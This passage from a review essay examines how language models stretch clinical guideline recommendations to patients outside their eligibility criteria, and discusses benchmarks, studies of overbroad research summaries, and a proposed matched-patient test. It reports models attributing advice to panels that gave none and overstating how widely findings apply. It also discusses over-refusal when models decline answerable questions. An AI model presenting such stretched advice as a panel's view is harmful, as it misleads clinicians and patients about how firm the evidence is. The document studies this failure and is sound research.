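Even if the relative effect carries over to a new patient, the recommendation may not. For example, a hypothetical drug cuts events by a quarter and seriously harms 1% of the people who take it, whatever their baseline risk (the risk of an event without treatment). The table shows the results for 1,000 people at three levels of baseline risk.

| Baseline risk | Events without the drug | Events with the drug | Events prevented | Serious harms |
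|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 75 | 25 | 10 |
| 4% | 40 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 2% | 20 | 15 | 5 | 10 |

Suppose a drug reduces the risk of an event by 25% and causes 10 serious harms per 1,000 patients treated, and that an event and a serious harm are about equally bad. At a baseline risk of 10%, the drug prevents 25 events per 1,000 patients, so a panel should recommend it. At 2% it prevents only 5, so the panel should advise against it. The benefits and harms balance at a baseline risk of 4%. A doctor who relies on a trial in high-risk patients could therefore make the wrong decision for a low-risk patient, even if the trial measured the relative effect perfectly.

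A drug can benefit ordinary patients much less than it benefits trial participants. *Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions*, a systematic review, gives the example of ACE inhibitors, blood pressure drugs that doctors also use to prevent kidney failure in people with chronic kidney disease. According to the trials, doctors would need to treat between 9 and 25 people for about three years to prevent one case. In ordinary clinical populations, the estimate is more than 100, because those patients are less likely to reach kidney failure and more likely to die of something else first.

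The same review found that researchers usually select participants with a higher risk of the outcome they hope to prevent and a lower risk of side effects. Extending a result to excluded patients therefore tends to overstate the benefit and understate the harm. If the invented drug seriously harmed 2% of the excluded patients instead of 1%, the break-even point would rise from 4% to 8%.

When a decision is close, a less than compelling reason can also change it. At a baseline risk of 5%, the drug prevents 12.5 events per 1,000 people and still causes 10 harms. A doctor who is only 70% sure that the benefit carries over at all should expect it to prevent 8.75 events, too few to justify the 10 harms. At a baseline risk of 10%, a doctor with the same doubt should expect it to prevent 17.5 events, so the drug is still worthwhile.

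Another problem with calling the relative effect stable is that it can be expressed in more than one way. At a baseline risk of 10%, the drug multiplies the number of people who have an event by 0.75 and the number who avoid one by about 1.028 (from 900 to 925 per 1,000). If the second ratio stayed the same at a baseline risk of 2%, the number avoiding an event would rise from 980 to about 1,007 per 1,000, which is impossible. At most one of the two ratios can stay the same when baseline risk changes. Many researchers expect it to be the first for treatments that lower a risk, but others disagree.

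High baseline risk can also support extending a recommendation. Patient B's ten-year risk is high, so if the relative effect is the same, a statin would prevent more events among people like B than among typical 60-year-olds. This is probably the best argument for treating B, although people of B's age are also more likely to die of something else before they benefit.

### How panels handle indirectness

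GRADE gives panels a formal way to record doubts about whether evidence applies to their question. A panel first defines the question by population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). It then looks for indirectness, which is any mismatch between that question and the studies as researchers carried them out. For example, a trial that aimed for a broad population may have enrolled mostly low-risk patients.

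If the trials included both younger and older people, the panel can test whether the effect differs between them. If nearly all the participants were young, it has to judge from basic research and from similar conditions, a method that Guyatt and colleagues call "less secure". When the panel thinks the effect is likely to differ substantially, it lowers the certainty of the evidence by one level. It may lower the certainty by two levels, particularly if the trials measured only a distant stand-in for the outcome that matters, such as calcium and phosphate metabolism instead of fractures.

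Guyatt and colleagues consider a lower rating unlikely when only the population differs, because they think relative effects are usually similar across populations. Core GRADE therefore builds in the default that Fuller criticised. Anyone reading a guideline, or a model's summary of one, can see evidence rated as moderate or even high when the trials enrolled few people like the patient.

Panels still have to look for exceptions, which can reverse a recommendation. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, trials showed that certain antibody treatments reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization recommended them. After the omicron variant became dominant, laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised it far less well than the earlier virus. No trial had tested them against omicron. The panel judged the original trials to be only very indirect evidence and issued strong recommendations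 against the same drugs. Patients in the omicron period could match the trial participants in age, sex and severity of illness, but they were infected with a variant against which the drugs were less likely to work.

Evidence of harm often carries over to other patients better than evidence of benefit. One group of reviewers wanted to know how much bleeding to expect with mechanical heart valves in people on dialysis, because these valves require long-term blood thinners. The direct evidence was of very low certainty, so they turned to five trials of the blood thinner warfarin in other populations, in which it roughly tripled the rate of bleeding (ratio 2.99, confidence interval 1.46 to 6.13). They lowered the rating because this evidence was indirect, but still considered it moderate-certainty evidence of more bleeding. Assuming that a drug's benefits carry over so easily from one disease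 to another would be much riskier.

Panels do not always disclose that they have relied on indirect evidence. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study in which most recommendations labelled as expert opinion rested on indirect evidence. A model's summary of such a recommendation cannot include a warning that the panel left out.

### The ketogenic diet: an extension with a label and a limit

Pyruvate dehydrogenase complex deficiency is a rare genetic disorder in which cells cannot properly turn glucose into energy. It particularly affects the brain, which gets most of its energy from glucose. A ketogenic diet, very high in fat and low in carbohydrate, makes the body produce ketones, which the brain can use in place of glucose.

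Faults in several genes can cause pyruvate dehydrogenase complex deficiency, but most cases involve *PDHA1*. In *Consensus Guidelines for Diagnosis and Management of Pyruvate Dehydrogenase Complex Deficiency*, Keshavan, Neugebauer and colleagues (2026) recommend the diet for four other genetic forms as well. They acknowledge in the same statement that the evidence "largely pertains to patients with *PDHA1* variants", but they extend the recommendation because the forms share an underlying disease process. They grade the recommendation I for strength and C for evidence, and list its source as expert opinion.

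The evidence is weak even for *PDHA1*. It consists of single case reports, small descriptive groups and uncontrolled observational studies, most of which assessed outcomes subjectively. Keshavan and colleagues note that the effects of the diet are difficult to separate from the natural course of the disease without controlled studies. Extending the recommendation adds a second uncertainty to one that was already large. But the panel acknowledges this uncertainty, so a doctor who doubts the reasoning can see exactly what to question.

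The panel excluded DLD deficiency, although the *DLD* gene codes for one of the complex's components. Other enzyme complexes also use that component, so a fault in the gene affects several complexes at once. The panel considered this form too different in its symptoms, biochemistry and management to include, and lists it among the disorders in which the ketogenic diet is contraindicated.

The argument that the same diet should help because the same complex is deficient is plausible and sounds like the panel's own, but for a patient with DLD deficiency it leads to a diet that the panel warns against. In *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (2013), Howick, Glasziou and Aronson caution more generally that people often overlook the difficulties of extending results on the basis of how a treatment works.

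For a patient with a fault in *PDHX*, one of the four added genes, a model can correctly state that the guideline recommends the diet. The panel has already extended the recommendation to this gene, and the patient meets the criteria. The model should still mention that most of the evidence comes from a different form of the disease, or it will make the recommendation sound firmer than it is.

### Questions that no guideline answers

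Models could avoid overgeneralising by declining whenever a patient falls outside the guideline, but this could deprive people of useful help. The patients affected would mostly be those whom researchers have studied least. Declining would not count as over-refusal, since the guideline has no recommendation for these patients.

*When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much that might help. The researchers built OGCareBench, 639 questions about patients whose care goes beyond standard guidelines. They started with 53,617 published case reports, in which doctors describe unusual patients, and kept recent ones that few other articles had cited. They randomly selected 1,500 of these and used GPT-5.2 to extract the patient's history, the obstacles to standard care and whatever was new about the case. Each question gives the history up to the decisive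 moment and asks for the next step. Claude 4 Opus then changed details such as age and ethnicity and added illnesses that should not affect the answer. Eight physicians rated the results from 1 to 5 for realism and correctness, and the researchers kept only questions that scored 4 or 5.

GPT-5.2 answered 56% of the questions correctly from memory, and the best specialised medical model answered 42%. When the researchers supplied case reports retrieved from the collection, GPT-5.2's score rose to as much as 82%. A model that always declined to answer would have scored zero and given no help to a doctor with one of these patients.

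The 82% probably overstates performance on real patients, because the collection included the report each question came from, and a real patient may have no such precedent. GPT-5.2 also helped write the questions and judged all the answers, including its own, although physicians agreed with 93% of a sample of 100 judgements. Even when the researchers gave models the right report directly, the models often added treatments that the report did not call for, and sometimes dropped a condition or qualification that the answer needed.

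The benchmark also does not measure whether a model extends advice responsibly. Lee and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its main recommendation matched what the doctors did in the published case. An answer that described the treatment as standard guideline care would score the same as one that said that no guideline applied and that the idea came from a single patient. Claude 4 Opus made only changes meant to leave the answer the same, so the benchmark does not test whether a model notices when a new patient differs from the old one in a way that matters.

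OGCareBench is a good argument against having models abstain whenever a guideline does not cover the patient, but it does not show that models can be trusted to extend guidelines. Matching one published case also does not prove that the treatment worked, since a patient who recovers after an unusual treatment might have recovered without it.

### What a justified extension must show

An extension is justified only if the answer identifies it as an extension. The answer should state what the guideline does and does not cover, and whether the panel excluded the patient's group, found the evidence insufficient or did not mention the group. For patient D, this would lead the doctor to a different guideline, which is more useful than any argument for extending the first one.

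The answer then has to explain why the patient is like the people the recommendation covers in the ways that affect the treatment. This is the positive support Fuller asked for. A shared diagnosis or mechanism may be enough, but a reason that would equally justify treating someone with DLD deficiency is too broad. The answer should also make clear whether the reason comes from studies or from an inference about how the treatment works.

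Finally, the model has to identify what could make the patient different from those the guideline covers. Even the permissive rule requires looking for such differences. The search should cover the patient's baseline risk, other illnesses, other medicines and likelihood of harm from the treatment, because the same relative benefit can be worth having for one person and not for another.

A justified answer for patient B might run as follows. The USPSTF makes no recommendation about starting a statin at 79, because it found the evidence insufficient. The relative benefit did not appear to differ by age in the trials, and B's risk is high, so a statin could prevent more events than it would in a younger person. However, data on people over 75 are limited, and in the trial that enrolled people aged 70 to 82, those without cardiovascular disease were no less likely to die if they took a statin.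 The decision should depend on B's other illnesses and medicines, and on how much B wants to avoid a heart attack or stroke. If a model cannot supply the reasons and the possible differences, it should give only the first sentence of this answer, which states the USPSTF's position.

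## What studies have measured

A model asked about patient B could give that careful answer or just repeat the grade B recommendation. Six works from 2025 and 2026 come close to measuring how often models do the latter, but none counts the recommendations a model gives for patients outside a guideline's criteria. The widest comparison, published in July 2026, leaves those patients to future research. The evidence is therefore indirect, and some of it suggests that models are not simply overconfident.

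### Topics on which the panel found too little evidence

Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026), in *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, tested 35 models on all 142 recommendations and I statements on the USPSTF website in May 2025. They tested 28 models in 2025 and 10 in 2026, including three in both years. For each topic, GPT-4o wrote a question from someone in the relevant population, such as a 70-year-old man who has smoked and wants to know about screening for an aortic aneurysm. The researchers added a statement that the user wanted only "non-binding, hypothetical advice". GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether each answer matched the USPSTF's position.

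Of the 142 topics, 58 are I statements, so the test includes people in patient B's position.

| USPSTF grade | Topics | Answers that matched, 2025 | Answers that matched, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 85% | 93% |
| B | 40 | 73% | 84% |
| C | 8 | 92% | 95% |
| D | 22 | 62% | 83% |
| I (insufficient evidence) | 58 | 28% | 41% |
| All | 142 | 55% | 68% |

Newer models did better on every grade, but even in 2026 they matched fewer than half of the I statements. Based on the number of topics and the match rates, I statements accounted for an estimated two thirds of all disagreements in 2025 and three quarters in 2026.

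Johnson and Gaissmaier attribute most of the disagreement to hedging. They had GPT-4.1 mini sort the answers into those that recommended the service, those that advised against it, those that equivocated or told the user to seek more information, and those that reported a lack of evidence. It put 98% of the 2025 answers and 85% of the 2026 answers in the equivocating group. This is evidence against the idea that models confidently recommend treatment to everyone who asks.

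But a model can hedge without reporting a gap. Advice to weigh one's own goals and talk to a doctor is close to what a grade C means, which the researchers think is why models matched grade C topics so often. Grade C advice sounds cautious, but giving it to patient B implies a small net benefit that the panel did not find at B's age.

Hedging also explains the disagreements less well than the researchers suggest. If it caused most of them, agreement with the USPSTF should have changed when hedging did. Removing the words about non-binding advice lowered the share of hedged answers from 85% to 51%, and putting worked examples in the prompt raised it to 98%, but agreement changed little in either case.

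A wrong answer on an I statement could recommend the service, advise against it or just be vague, and the match rate does not distinguish between these. In a second task, the researchers asked the models to assign the letter grade themselves, which left much less room for vagueness. The best two models in 2026 matched 134 of the 142 grades (94%), and all ten together matched 80%. The models again had the most trouble with I statements. A miss on one of these means that the model supplied a grade the panel had withheld, unless it gave no letter at all. The supplied grade looks a lot like overgeneralisation if the panel grades the same service for another group, as it does with statins, but it is a hallucination if the panel grades the service for nobody.

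All the study's simulated users belonged to the population in the USPSTF's statement, so none of them resembled patients C or D. Johnson and Gaissmaier explain that being outside a population does not automatically cancel the recommendation. They are right that it does not turn the recommendation into advice against the service, but a test could still check the model's answers for an acknowledgement that the panel made no recommendation for such patients. The study also had no human raters. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to rate the answers twice and got nearly the same ratings (kappa 0.89 in 2025 and 0.94 in 2026), which shows that the rater was consistent but not that it was correct.

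### Advice where a panel gave none

In *Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair*, Śmietański, Zamkowski and Tyszka (2026) had GPT-5.1 draft a guideline on parastomal hernia, a bulge through the abdominal wall beside a stoma (a surgical opening for the bowel). They uploaded 52 clinical papers, chosen to mirror the evidence behind the European Hernia Society's 2017 guideline, and two papers on guideline methods. They told the model to use GRADE and to answer the same nine clinical questions as the human panel.

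The model's recommendations mostly matched the panel's on well-studied questions. For instance, both recommended a synthetic mesh to prevent hernias when surgeons create a permanent end colostomy. They differed where the evidence was very weak.

| Question | Human panel, 2017 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Watchful waiting when there are few or no symptoms | No recommendation | Weak recommendation in favour |
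| Laparoscopic (keyhole) or open surgery | No recommendation | Weak recommendation to consider laparoscopy in suitable patients |
| Position of the mesh in open repair | Evidence insufficient | Suggestion to place it behind the muscle or just outside the abdominal lining |
| Biologic mesh laid over the muscle | No recommendation for or against | Strong recommendation against one type, cross-linked collagen |
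| Biologic mesh to prevent a hernia | No recommendation | Suggestion against routine use |

In every row, GPT-5.1 gave advice where the panel had given none. It left one other question open, on the route for creating the stoma, where the panel had also declined to choose. It could therefore return "no recommendation", but it did so less often than the surgeons.

Most of its extra recommendations were weak, and the model gave reasons for them. It supported watchful waiting because hernias often come back after repair and many of those visible on a scan never cause symptoms, which a clinician might well find persuasive. The strong recommendation against collagen mesh, which Śmietański and colleagues call "arguably too assertive", is harder to defend because it came from one long-term series of patients with a very high recurrence rate.

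None of this is overgeneralisation as defined earlier, because the researchers asked the model to write its own recommendations and it did not attribute them to the European panel. The study does provide some evidence that a model asked for a recommendation will make one even if little supports it. This could do more harm in a chatbot, where the user asks what the guideline recommends and takes the answer as the panel's view.

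The researchers gave the model the 2017 guideline itself, so its agreement on the well-studied questions is less impressive than it looks. They also told it not simply to replicate the guideline's conclusions, which may have encouraged the departures. They used one model in one session, and the two surgeons who compared the answers did not calculate how well they agreed with each other.

The paper also scored the model generously. It rated a weak recommendation from the model as "partial alignment" with a panel that had made no recommendation, although it defined partial alignment as advice in the same general direction. It reports full or near-full alignment on six of the nine questions, but its own comparison lists four as fully aligned and a fifth as split.

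### Standard advice for patients who differ from the standard

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on the records of real patients, whereas the hernia study involved no patients. The study used gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to review the medicines of 277 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside in England. The model received each patient's coded history but no free-text notes, and had no access to guidelines. It had to list any problems and propose what to do about them, and an experienced clinician then marked its output.

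The model flagged all 206 patients who the clinician thought had a problem, a sensitivity of 100%. It was much less reliable at identifying what the problem was and how to fix it. It identified the issues fully and correctly for 121 of the 206 patients, and proposed the right action for 71 of those (34% of the 206). It also correctly found no problem in another 59 patients, so 130 of its 277 reviews (46.9%) were fully correct.

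The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Acting with too much confidence when the record was uncertain | 51 |
| Applying standard guidelines without adjusting for the patient | 49 |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 |
| Getting facts wrong | 25 |
| Choosing the right goal but an unsafe way to reach it | 23 |

The 49 failures to adjust for the patient are the closest to overgeneralisation. In one, an 80-year-old woman with heart disease, kidney disease and documented frailty had stopped taking aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta blocker nine months earlier. The model flagged all four drugs as omissions and recommended restarting them. The clinician considered this inappropriate at her stage of life, though it might have suited someone younger.

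She may well have met the eligibility criteria for all four drugs. Heart disease guidelines cover people with heart disease, and many do not exclude frail patients. If so, the recommendations did apply to her and the error was in following them. Some of the other 48 patients may have been outside a guideline's criteria, but the category does not separate them from patients the guideline covered. The 49 cases are reasonable evidence that a model can give too little weight to what is unusual about a patient, but they should not all be counted as overgeneralisations.

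Normand and colleagues deliberately included many patients with known prescribing risks, so 49 out of 277 is not a rate for ordinary practice. They also had only one clinician, who could see the model's output while judging it. To estimate how much this influenced the marking, they ran the model ten times on each patient. The consistency of its yes-or-no flags predicted 87.8% agreement with a fixed answer, but the clinician had agreed with the model 95.7% of the time. Seeing the output probably also inflated the model's sensitivity, which was measured as perfect.

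The prompt for the medication reviews also affected the failures. It instructed the model to propose specific actions that directly resolve the problem, and listed "Refer to specialist" without further detail as unacceptable. In 42 patients, the model then acted before gathering information it needed. Johnson and Gaissmaier invited tentative advice, and nearly every answer was hedged. The two studies used different models and tasks, so a direct comparison would be unfair, but together they suggest that how confident a model appears depends heavily on the prompt's instructions. The medication review prompt also instructed the model to consider whether a patient was receiving palliative care and whether the current treatment might be worth its risks, but the model still made 49 errors of this type.

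#### The furosemide case

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, describe a single patient for whom standard advice was wrong. She was 87, with an irregular heartbeat, heart failure, low potassium and swollen legs, and she often did not take her medicines as prescribed. A scan showed her heart was pumping less well than before. Her drugs included diltiazem, for her heart, and furosemide, which makes the body shed fluid.

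Her doctor worked out that the drugs were part of the problem. Diltiazem can cause swollen legs, and the furosemide she took for the swelling was lowering her potassium. Doctors call this a prescribing cascade. The doctor replaced diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and cut the number of daily tablets, and she improved.

OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinicians that cites guidelines and other medical literature, recommended increasing the furosemide and described its plan as "guideline-directed". Two versions of ChatGPT for health professionals also missed the cascade, but they did identify that the patient was not taking her medicines reliably.

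More furosemide is ordinary advice for a patient with heart failure and fluid in the legs, and the patient in this case appeared to fit that description. Kaul and Khurshid point out that guidelines do not usually cover prescribing cascades, because identifying one requires tracing the order in which doctors added the drugs. No eligibility criterion excluded her, so checking her features against the criteria might not have flagged the answer. The case therefore falls just outside the definition of overgeneralisation, but it is a good example of harm that the definition does not include. The researchers chose this single case to support an argument against relying on guidelines, so it cannot show how often such harm occurs.

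### Why guideline benchmarks cannot see the error

Although many guideline benchmarks are available, none of these results gives a rate of overgeneralisation. Researchers usually write test cases by starting from a recommendation and inventing a patient who fits it, because that gives them a correct answer to mark against. Every patient in the test is therefore covered by a recommendation, so the test cannot detect whether a model ignores eligibility criteria.

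*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* introduces CPGBench, which contains 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and, for each one, a generated conversation in which the recommendation applies. The low adherence scores mentioned earlier therefore come entirely from patients the guidelines cover, as do the results of the endoscopy study of GPT-5's tone.

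In CPGBench, the models recognised the content of most recommendations but correctly named the guideline behind only 4% to 30% of them. GPT-5, from 2025, scored highest. A model that recognises advice but can't identify its source can easily make errors like the one with patient D, where a correct treatment is attributed to the wrong panel.

#### A benchmark with "not applicable" as a possible answer

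The MEGA-CDP benchmark comes closer to testing for gaps. Chen, Jiang and colleagues built it from 2,274 guidelines in English and Chinese (*Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, 2026).

1. GPT-5.2 converted each guideline into a tree of yes-or-no questions about the patient, with a conclusion at the end of each branch.
2. The software listed every route from the top of a tree to a conclusion, which produced 42,353 pathways.
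3. GPT-5.2 wrote a patient case to fit each pathway.

The researchers then tested 16 models on 7,458 of these cases. They put the full guideline in the prompt and told each model to either state one conclusion from the guideline or reply that the guideline is not applicable.

The developers designed each case so that a model can resolve it from the guideline. "Not applicable" is therefore never meant to be the right answer, so including it as an option does not test for overgeneralisation. The paper reports how often the models reached the right conclusion and how closely they followed the pathway, but not how often they replied "not applicable". That count would be useful as a measure of over-refusal on answerable cases.

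The wrong answers could also contain overgeneralisations. When the models were given the whole case, their accuracy ranged from 58% to 76%, so even the most accurate one, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was wrong on about a quarter of the cases. A wrong answer may be a conclusion from another branch of the tree, a conclusion the guideline does not contain, or "not applicable". In the first case, the model has given the patient a recommendation meant for someone else, even with the guideline in its prompt. The researchers could separate these errors without running new tests by comparing each wrong answer with the other conclusions in the same tree.

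Accuracy fell much further, to between 4% and 45%, when the models had to gather the facts by asking a simulated patient one question at a time. The patient always answered yes or no, and made up a plausible detail if the case did not contain one. This kept the conversation going, but it meant the test had no cases in which a fact was unavailable and the model should have said that it could not yet tell whether the recommendation applied.

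The tree itself may hide gaps in the guideline, because every question needs a "yes" branch and a "no" branch, and both must eventually reach a conclusion. If GPT-5.2 turned the USPSTF statin statement into a tree that asks whether the patient is at least 40, patient C would take the "no" branch, for which the statement has no recommendation. GPT-5.2 could write there that the guideline makes no recommendation, or it could write "do not prescribe a statin", which is the mistake of denying the antecedent. The developers instructed GPT-5.2 not to add outside knowledge. When they checked the material from 500 guidelines for contradictions and unsupported logic, they found problems in fewer than 0.5% of pathways and 1% of cases, but they did not report separately on branches where the guideline has no recommendation.

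#### What the marking rewards

Even a benchmark that included uncovered patients could mark them badly. OGCareBench, for example, does not mark attribution.

Benchmarks that rely on doctors' judgement also draw on guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid examined HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. About 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions came directly from a passage in a guideline or similar document. By their account of large studies, doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time in everyday practice. Some departures from guidelines are poor practice, but others are doctors adjusting for the patient. A marking scheme that contains only the guideline's advice can penalise a model for making the same adjustments, and could have given full marks for increasing the furosemide.

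### A direct test with matched patients

A test of overgeneralisation needs patients for whom the guideline makes no recommendation, where the correct answer is to say so. It also needs patients the guideline covers, or a model could get a perfect score by never recommending anything. Matched pairs provide both, because the two patients in each pair differ in only one feature, which puts one inside the eligibility criteria and the other outside.

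The examples below use the USPSTF statin statement. Each invented patient has hypertension, a stated ten-year risk of 15% and no cardiovascular disease, and does not take a statin.

| Feature that changes | Covered patient | Uncovered patient | What the statement contains for the uncovered patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 75 | 76 | An I statement |
| LDL cholesterol | 185 mg/dL | 195 mg/dL | A note that the recommendation does not apply |
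| Familial hypercholesterolaemia | No | Yes | A note that the recommendation does not apply |

The case has to state the ten-year risk because age is part of the risk calculation. If the model had to calculate the risk, changing the age would change two criteria at once. Pairs should also vary in the age gap between the patients. A model that treats patients aged 75 and 76 alike may have missed an exact cut-off, but if it treats patients aged 60 and 79 alike, it has probably ignored the age limit altogether.

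The tester asks what the USPSTF recommends for each patient, in separate conversations so that the model cannot compare them, and scores the pair.

| Covered patient | Uncovered patient | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the recommendation | Reports that there is none | Both correct |
| Gives the recommendation | Gives it as the panel's advice | Overgeneralisation |
| Declines or reports a gap | Reports that there is none | Over-refusal |
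| Declines or reports a gap | Gives it as the panel's advice | Both errors |

A justified extension counts as correct for the uncovered patient because the model first reports that the guideline does not cover them. An answer that the panel advises against a statin is wrong for both patients and should be counted separately.

Suppose a tester runs 100 pairs, each with one covered and one uncovered patient. A model that always gives the recommendation overgeneralises for all 100 uncovered patients and never refuses a covered one. A model that always declines does the reverse. Both get half of the 200 answers right, so overall accuracy does not distinguish the unsafe model from the useless one. A third model that is right about 90 covered and 70 uncovered patients scores 80% overall. If all its errors are of the two types in the table, its over-refusal rate is 10% and its overgeneralisation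 rate is 30%. A hospital would want to know both rates.

Normand and colleagues used a similar method for a different purpose. They made three copies of each patient's record that differed only in one line, which described the patient as White, Asian or Black. The average scores were almost identical (0.472, 0.474 and 0.471), as one would hope, since that line should not have affected the review. A test of overgeneralisation would instead change a line that should affect the answer, but it would be sensible to include some pairs with an irrelevant change too, to see how often a model's answer varies anyway.

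A model's answers to the same question may vary a lot. When Normand and colleagues ran the same records ten times, only 27 of 190 patients (14%) got highly consistent scores. A tester who asks once about each patient could mistake this noise for a response to the changed criterion, so each question needs several runs. The test also needs enough patient pairs, because a model that makes no errors on 100 uncovered patients could still have a true error rate as high as about 3%.

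The answer key is the hardest part to produce, because someone has to read the whole guideline, including the notes on its population, to confirm that it has no recommendation for the second patient. Scoring can be simpler. Without seeing the key, reviewers could record whether each answer recommends the treatment, attributes a recommendation to the panel or reports a gap in the guideline, and a program could compare their records with the key. This would avoid the problem in the medication study, where the clinician judged each case with the model's conclusion on the screen.

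A test for overgeneralisation could build on the published code and data of Johnson and Gaissmaier, who had GPT-4o write a question from a member of each USPSTF population. A tester could ask for a second question from someone who falls just outside that population, and have a clinician check it. Running each pair with and without the guideline in the prompt would help distinguish models that do not know the criteria from models that have them but do not apply them.

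## Why models drop or stretch the criteria

A model might give patient B the grade B recommendation for any of several reasons. Most of the evidence for these reasons comes from tasks that resemble one part of answering a guideline question, such as summarising a text, judging how widely a claim applies, deciding whether to answer, or noticing an unusual detail. Each reason therefore needs its own argument for why the results would carry over to guidelines.

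### Limits lost in restatement

A model usually shortens a recommendation when it repeats it, and the age range, risk threshold and exclusions are easy to cut. "Adults aged 40 to 75 with a risk factor and a ten-year risk of 10% or more" might become "adults at increased risk of heart disease", which describes patient B quite well. The limits can also be missing from the model's training data, which include news reports and web pages whose writers had already shortened the recommendation.

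Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured a similar loss in summaries of research. Ten models produced 4,900 summaries of 100 abstracts from four leading medical journals, 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary and psychology journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 100 full articles reporting clinical studies. Four of the models were in wide use in January 2024, and the researchers tested the other six in March 2025.

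Two researchers then coded each original and each summary as restricted or generalised. A text counted as generalised if it stated a result in at least one of these ways:

- as a generic, meaning a general statement without a quantifier such as "many" or "75%" (for example, "parental warmth is protective");
- in the present tense, which extends a finding beyond the people in the study;
- as a recommendation to act, where the original only described a result.

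A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and agreed closely with the first two (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95).

Peters and Chin-Yee also varied the prompt. The simple prompt was only a request for a summary, the step-by-step prompt added an instruction to work through the problem systematically, and the accuracy prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows the results for the medical abstracts, 20% of which were already generalised.

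| Model | Generalised, simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested | not tested |

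Across all models and abstracts, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the originals. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so they exaggerate differences between large percentages. The Claude models and GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the originals. Most of the newer models generalised more than the older ones, and they erred mainly by broadening conclusions. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 medical abstracts and narrowed those of three.

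People generalised less than the models when summarising the same research. All 100 full articles had summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for other experts. These summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones (confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Press officers or journalists might have generalised more than these experts.

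Asking models for accuracy raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (1.11 to 3.26), and the share of DeepSeek's conclusions that were generalised rose from 46% to 87%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant when told not to, but they did not test that explanation. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model selects its next token, did help. The odds were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7, though many chatbots do not let users change this setting.

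These rates do not apply directly to guidelines. A recommendation is already in the present tense and tells clinicians what to do, so two of the three features would not be errors in a summary of a recommendation. A summary can also count as generalised while keeping the right patients. DeepSeek's summary of a study of weight-loss surgery specified adults with obesity, but it counted as generalised because it stated the finding as a generic claim.

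Another example is much closer to a lost eligibility criterion. A trial compared aspirin with enoxaparin for preventing blood clots in patients who had a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis. LLaMA 3.3's summary left out the osteoarthritis, so its conclusion would also cover someone who needed a new hip after a fracture. Peters and Chin-Yee found strong evidence that many models broaden what they summarise. They did not count omissions like this one separately, so their evidence that models drop the criteria that decide who gets a treatment is only suggestive.

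### General statements read as universal

The most common change in those summaries was replacing a quantified statement with a generic. "Statins prevent heart attacks" is a generic, and it is true even though some people who take statins still have heart attacks. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this tolerance of exceptions a hallmark of generics. In *Penguins Don't Fly* (2022), Allaway, Hwang and colleagues give the example that birds can fly, although penguins and newborn birds cannot. They also point out that the databases of common knowledge used in language research rarely list such exceptions.

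A model could mistake a generic statement for a rule that applies to everyone. It could infer from "statins prevent heart attacks" that a statin will help patient B, and then easily attribute the advice to take one to the USPSTF.

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested how broadly people and models interpret such statements. They collected 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine, including one that statins reduce the risk of major cardiovascular events. Each conclusion had a generic version, a past-tense version and a version hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". They asked 432 people to rate how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. They also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

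| Group | Rating of generics compared with laypeople's |
|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | 0.48 points lower |
| Psychologists | 0.32 points lower |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.25 points higher |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.53 points higher |

ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek both rated the claims as broader than laypeople did, while the experts rated them as narrower. Putting a claim in the past tense made psychologists and biomedical researchers rate it as considerably narrower, but this effect was weaker in the models than in laypeople. When asked how best to report a treatment that had worked in a study, ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified generic claim, "XYZ is an effective treatment", in 52% of its answers. DeepSeek chose it in 4% of its answers, and 6% of the people who made a choice picked it.

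A high rating may be reasonable. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related findings, and the claim about statins rests on many trials. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that their scale does not separate how broad a sentence sounds from how widely the respondent expects the finding to hold. Also, no respondent had to apply a claim to a patient.

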